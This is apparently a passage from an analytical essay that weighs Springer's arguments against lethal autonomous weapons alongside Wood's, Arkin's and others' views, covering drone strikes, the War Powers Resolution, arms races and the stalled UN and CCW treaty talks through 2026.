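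Wood also says the law does not require anyone to guess at hidden intentions. A fighter has to express surrender clearly, for example by dropping his weapon and raising his hands, and Wood says machines can reliably recognize such gestures. The man at the trench has done only half of this, so on Wood's reading he may not yet be protected as someone surrendering. Being badly wounded would protect him only if his wounds left him unable to defend himself and the attacker should recognize this from the information reasonably available.

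Wood gives the example of an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An armed autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood argues that the commander is attacking the headquarters in both cases, so the law would require using the drone, which kills fewer civilians. Many people will feel that shooting a secretary because of her telephone is worse than killing her by bombing the building. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent and so cannot target her in the legal sense.

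This example is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons must always violate distinction, but it depends largely on a person having already found the headquarters and established that it is military. LOCAAS would have searched for targets that nobody had yet found. The protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. With a bomb, there are only seconds to notice this, but while a drone moves through a building or searches a valley for an hour, the facts have plenty of time to change, and its commander may have no way of finding out. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti had argued years earlier that exercising this kind of discretion is a continuing duty, which an army can't discharge in advance by writing a program.

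The rule on surrender is also less settled than Wood's main text suggests. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol says that a defenseless enemy is out of the fight "whether or not he has laid down arms". Wood rejects this in a note, arguing that even an unarmed person can choose to keep fighting. If the commentary is right, an attacker may have to recognize helplessness as well as a signal of surrender, which is closer to the judgment Springer has in mind.

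Wood also relies on human judgment. In his account, the commander has to know what the weapon does badly, who is likely to be nearby and whether the target is worth the risk. The commander now makes the hard decision at launch rather than at the moment of firing, and at launch knows less about the people the weapon will encounter.

### Human judgment since 2020

Springer said in 2020 that humans "still" make better judgments in difficult situations, so he may have expected machines to catch up. Machines have clearly improved at recognition. Horowitz (2016) wrote that robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from a person holding a stick still seemed to be "on the horizon". About a decade later, Wood wrote that machines could recognize enemy uniforms and that some autonomous platforms could recognize gestures of surrender. But he gave his imaginary drone only medium reliability at spotting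 weapons. He assumed that rating and did not take it from a test, but it is telling that a defender of these weapons thought it realistic.

The most capable AI models may not help much. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz called it "very reasonable" for the AI company Anthropic to say that large language models are not right for autonomous weapons. Jules Hurst's warning about recognition software operating in conditions unlike those it was trained on still applies, since an enemy has reason to create such conditions.

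Better recognition would not answer every form of Springer's objection. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was on patrol in Afghanistan in 2004 when a girl of five or six circled his team with a couple of goats. According to Drone Wars UK's review of his book *Army of None*, the soldiers realized she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. The soldiers didn't shoot her, though Scharre believes the laws of war allowed it. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he still defended human judgment in war despite its flaws.

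Arkin's governor might have spared the girl too, because it permits an attack only if a rule requires it and no rule forbids it. But an officer could easily write a rule to engage enemy spotters without imagining a child with goats. The soldiers saw that she was different without a special rule. This supports Springer's view of hard cases, though the survey from Iraq suggests that another patrol might have behaved worse. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare soldiers, remote pilots and machines on the same difficult cases, and neither Springer nor Arkin offers such a comparison.

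### Arkin's moratorium

Arkin does not want armies to rush these weapons into use. In 2013 he supported a UN investigator's call for a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He thought a ban premature and probably unenforceable, but said he was "not averse" to one if international society wanted it. The title of an article he published in 2015 states that "calling for a ban now is premature". The robots he envisions would work alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, in wars between states rather than counterinsurgencies.

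This brings Arkin much closer to Springer than their disagreement about judgment suggests. Neither would have sent an untested machine to look for insurgents in a village. Springer warned in 2015 that some country would almost certainly deploy killer robots unless an international agreement banned them.

Springer and Arkin differ on when the wait to use such weapons should end. Arkin would allow a robot that had shown it could obey the law better than soldiers, and thinks there might even be a moral duty to use it. He says some human must always bear responsibility for what it does. Springer objects that nobody can punish a machine, and this objection would still apply if the robot made only one mistake in a million.

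## Cheaper war, rivalry between states and the campaign for a ban

Springer expects military robots to make war more common. A government that sends machines puts none of its own soldiers at risk, so its leaders face milder political consequences for attacking and attack more often. In Springer and Whitt's podcast, he says the political consequences of risking robots are "almost nil", since "there's no grieving family if you lose a robot". The laws of armed conflict don't cover whether armies should be fighting at all, so a weapon could comply with all of them and still make war more common. Even a robot that made only one mistake in a million could result in many deaths if it led governments to fight more often.

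### From Reagan's raid to the drone strikes

Springer's main evidence, in the preface to *Outsourcing War to Machines*, is a contrast between presidents. Ronald Reagan and his advisers spent weeks discussing the consequences before the American raid on Libya in April 1986. They knew they were risking pilots' lives and international condemnation, and they approved a single night of bombing. George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump had remotely piloted aircraft, and by Springer's count they ordered strikes in at least a dozen countries, none of them an active conflict zone.

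The account of the 1986 raid on Libya is reasonably accurate. The raid came only ten days after the bombing of a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, but Reagan's advisers had been considering an attack since the winter. Two American airmen died in the raid. But the count of countries looks too high. Obama is usually said to have bombed seven, and Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria were certainly war zones.

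Much besides the aircraft had changed since Reagan's presidency. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible, and successive presidents stretched that authority to cover groups in many countries. Presidents also did not need drones to attack without risking pilots. In August 1998, Bill Clinton fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies.

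But a cruise missile, unlike a drone, can't circle over a house until its target comes out. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Warfare Under the Radar*, Peter W. Singer, who writes about military robots, counted almost 350 drone strikes in Pakistan. It is hard to imagine a president sending crewed bombers there that often, so the number of strikes is better evidence for Springer than the comparison with Reagan.

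In a podcast remark that the transcript prints under Whitt's name, but that reads like Springer's answer to her question, the speaker says Americans will accept heavy casualties if they believe a war is worth the losses. If that is true, removing the casualties matters most for small or doubtful operations that the public would not otherwise support. Springer's argument therefore fits the drone strikes but is weaker for major wars.

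Research partly supports Springer's claim that uncrewed aircraft make an armed attack "infinitely more likely", but the claim is much too strong. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke reported survey experiments in which Americans were more willing to support operations with drones than with ground troops, though the effect was far from uniform. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in wargames that players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Uncrewed aircraft may therefore cause more clashes while making each one less likely to escalate.

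Reducing the risk to a country's own soldiers does not always make war worse. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States was very reluctant to intervene against the genocide in Rwanda the following spring. It might have been more willing if it could have sent machines.

Nearly all of this evidence, however, concerns weapons that Springer's dark triad leaves out. Autonomy would probably make the problem worse, since one person could send out hundreds of aircraft. But a ban on the dark triad would still leave presidents with the remotely piloted aircraft on which he bases his argument.

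### Congress and the 60-day limit

Springer also says that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to notify Congress before putting American forces in harm's way, but not necessarily before sending only machines. In fact, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or of sending forces equipped for combat into foreign airspace. The president must also end the hostilities within 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal, unless Congress approves them.

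Obama did report to Congress when American forces began bombing Libya in March 2011, but he continued the bombing after the 60 days ran out in May. His administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the law, because it involved no ground troops, no sustained exchanges of fire and little danger of American casualties. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this reading before the Senate, although senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly rejected it. The House voted against authorizing the operation but also against restricting its funds, and the campaign lasted until October.

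American pilots were still flying over Libya, and Koh's argument would be even stronger for a war fought only by machines. In November 2025, the Trump administration used a version of the argument to defend its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. A Justice Department lawyer told Congress that the 60-day limit did not apply, partly because drones were carrying out most of the strikes and the boats' crews could not endanger Americans.

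Springer's claim about notification is weaker. In January 2020, weeks before the podcast came out, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and the White House sent Congress a War Powers notification within two days. So presidents have continued to tell Congress about such attacks, though they have escaped the deadline, which is arguably more important than notification.

Springer seems to have similar worries about the courts. In slides that FPRI posted in 2015, he set the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher linked to al-Qaeda, beside the Constitution's treason clause and its guarantees of a grand jury and a jury trial. Al-Awlaki's father had sued to have his son removed from the list of targets. A judge dismissed the case in December 2010, and a drone killed al-Awlaki the following September. Springer states no conclusion in the slides, but his choice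 of passages suggests that he saw the strike as punishment without trial.

### An army that never refuses

In his darker scenarios, Springer imagines leaders with "machine mercenaries" that would carry out orders whether or not they were constitutional. A president could fight a widespread war, and refuse any armistice, without persuading anyone to take part.

Springer says that a declaration of war effectively makes the president a dictator, which is an exaggeration. After Congress last declared war, in 1942, it still controlled the budget, and elections took place on schedule. But he is right that rulers depend on soldiers' consent. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and other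 officers led them instead. An army of robots would still need mechanics and programmers, but far fewer people could refuse. Arkin's ethical governor could block an unlawful order only if the president's engineers were unable to switch it off.

In the other scenario, two powers fight each other with machines. One side's machines win, but the losing state does not surrender, because in Springer's view states give up only after enormous human losses. The winner then turns its machines on the loser's population, and the result is "effectively a holocaust or a genocide". *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) draws on history and realist theory for a related conclusion. It argues that human passions would make machine wars "easier to start, harder to finish", and just as messy for civilians.

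States do sometimes surrender sooner. Denmark gave up within hours of the German invasion in April 1940, when German bombers over Copenhagen threatened the population. A state that had lost its machines might well surrender for the same reason before the killing began. If it did not, the winner would face fewer obstacles than earlier perpetrators of genocide. The organizers in Rwanda had to recruit a very large number of killers, whereas a government with enough autonomous weapons would need only people willing to launch them.

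### The scramble to copy

In his preface, Springer also predicts that fully autonomous weapons would probably be extremely effective when first used in battle, and that other countries would then "scramble to produce their own variants". He told Whitt that the start-up costs are enormous but that further copies are relatively easy to make. He thinks this race, combined with a greater willingness to use force, would probably trigger a catastrophic conflict that spread around the world.

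The scramble is the more plausible part. After Azerbaijan used remotely piloted Turkish TB2 drones to destroy Armenian armor in 2020, dozens of countries ordered them. *Revolutionary Technologies, International Politics, and War* describes major powers as "doubling down on military robots" as competition between them intensifies. Yet Israel's autonomous Harpy spread slowly and set off no comparable rush. It had a narrow job that most armies could do in other ways. Conspicuous success, rather than autonomy itself, seems to drive copying.

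A world war is a much larger step, and Springer doesn't explain it in the preface. States have raced to build weapons without fighting each other, as in the Cold War. Autonomous weapons might be more dangerous because they could respond to one another's attacks before anyone had time to negotiate, but Springer's argument is about cost rather than speed.

Springer's hopes for prevention are also hard to reconcile with this prediction. He writes that military robots are "simply too effective as a tool of war to be voluntarily relinquished", but calls for preventive measures in the same preface. In slides for a 2014 talk to teachers, he argued that the United States, as the leader in robotics and cyber war, could shape the revolution and prevent some of its harms.

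These statements are compatible if he accepts robots in general and wants to stop only the dark triad. That would explain the urgency, since a state gives up a weapon more easily before using it successfully. But he also says in the slides that early adopters gain a decisive advantage over opponents who don't adapt. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to build the weapons first and discuss limits later.

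Springer's book argues for limits on autonomous weapons and ends with chapters called "The Global Competition" and "The Road Map", but he does not specify those limits in his preface, podcast or slides. The closest he comes to a rule in these shorter statements is his preference for a human in the decision to kill. Combined with the dark triad, that preference implies a ban on autonomous weapons that search for targets and permission for those that guard, though this is an inference.

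### The campaign and its opponents

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, began work in 2013. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or cannot operate under meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, a critic's essay from New Paradigms Forum, quotes the campaign's argument that machines "lack the inherently human characteristics such as compassion" needed for complex ethical choices, and that they lack the judgment to assess proportionality or distinguish civilians from combatants.

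Springer shares the campaign's concern about accountability and its wish to keep people involved in decisions to kill. His 2015 warning suggests that he also sees a need for an international ban. But the two would probably ban different weapons. The campaign would ban a fixed gun that fires automatically at anyone who crosses a border fence, because it targets people, whereas Springer's test would seem to allow it because it is defensive. LOCAAS belongs to Springer's dark triad, but the campaign might accept it under strict enough controls because it targets tanks. The campaign's rule looks better for the gun, since a child who wanders through the fence is in as much danger from a defensive weapon as from an offensive one.

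David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argues in a Mitchell Institute essay (2024) that efforts to ban or over-regulate autonomous weapons are counterproductive. He says that responsibly designed weapons could comply with the laws of armed conflict and even make the use of force more ethical. A journal version, *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, cites the Pentagon's directive, which requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law.

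Deptula and Springer appear to agree that the weapons will be effective and that armed forces will want them, but they disagree about whether the existing rules are good enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* makes the most direct legal case against a ban. It argues that a new treaty aimed only at indiscriminate weapons would add nothing, because the law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably and makes it a war crime to use a weapon knowing that it can't reliably be directed at military targets.

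This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that robots will shoot the wrong people, but it does not address Springer's fears about frequent wars and obedient armies, which would remain even if every shot were lawful.

### Votes in New York, vetoes in Geneva

The campaign has easily won votes at the United Nations. The First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The coalition reported the results in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

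| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In 2026 the number of states supporting a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons rose again, to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Springer would recognize much of the 2025 resolution, which expresses concern about an arms race and about "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts".

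But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the states that matter most for Springer's scramble are the least supportive. Russia voted against all three resolutions in the table. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reported that China abstained in 2024, along with India, Israel and Ukraine, and that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained have been investing heavily in military AI. China has said that it favors banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that hardly any army would want, since they must, among other things, be impossible to switch off once launched.

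States have held their main talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The parties to this UN treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", without saying whether it would be binding. Support for moving to negotiations on that basis grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in early September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

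The decisive meeting was the treaty's review conference that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

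Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States weakened the wording, and the majority kept making concessions to win them over. In the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The agreed text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and Russia and the United States can each veto any later move toward binding rules.

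This outcome falls short of Springer's hope that American leadership would prevent the worst consequences. The United States helped shape it by resisting binding limits.

### Lasers and submarines

Some weapon bans do hold. In October 1995, parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing laser weapons that could blind, and a Chinese company had begun marketing one. The ban was narrow and still allowed armies to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Armies have not adopted blinding lasers as a standard weapon since.

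The rule limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships failed. In 1930 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first getting its crew and passengers to safety. They reaffirmed the rule in 1936, and Germany accepted it. But a submarine that surfaced to do this lost its concealment and could be attacked if the merchant ship was armed. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. The judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because American submarines had fought the same way in the Pacific.

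A ban on the dark triad, like the laser ban, would be narrow and leave related weapons alone, but its military disadvantage would be closer to that of the submarine rule. Armies gave up little with blinding lasers because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Requiring a person to approve each attack means keeping a radio link. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, which supports a ban, acknowledges that an enemy can disrupt or capture such a link, that it may reveal the weapon's location, and that it adds delay. In Ukraine, jamming has already pushed both sides toward more autonomy. Compliance would also be harder to check than with the laser ban, because inspectors can examine what a laser was built to do, while human approval may be only a setting in a weapon's software.

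Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines did this in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China, and more than 160 countries eventually joined their treaty. It greatly reduced the trade in mines and their use. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. All but Finland also abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers might keep many countries from buying them, but it would be least likely to restrain countries that expect to fight one of those powers.
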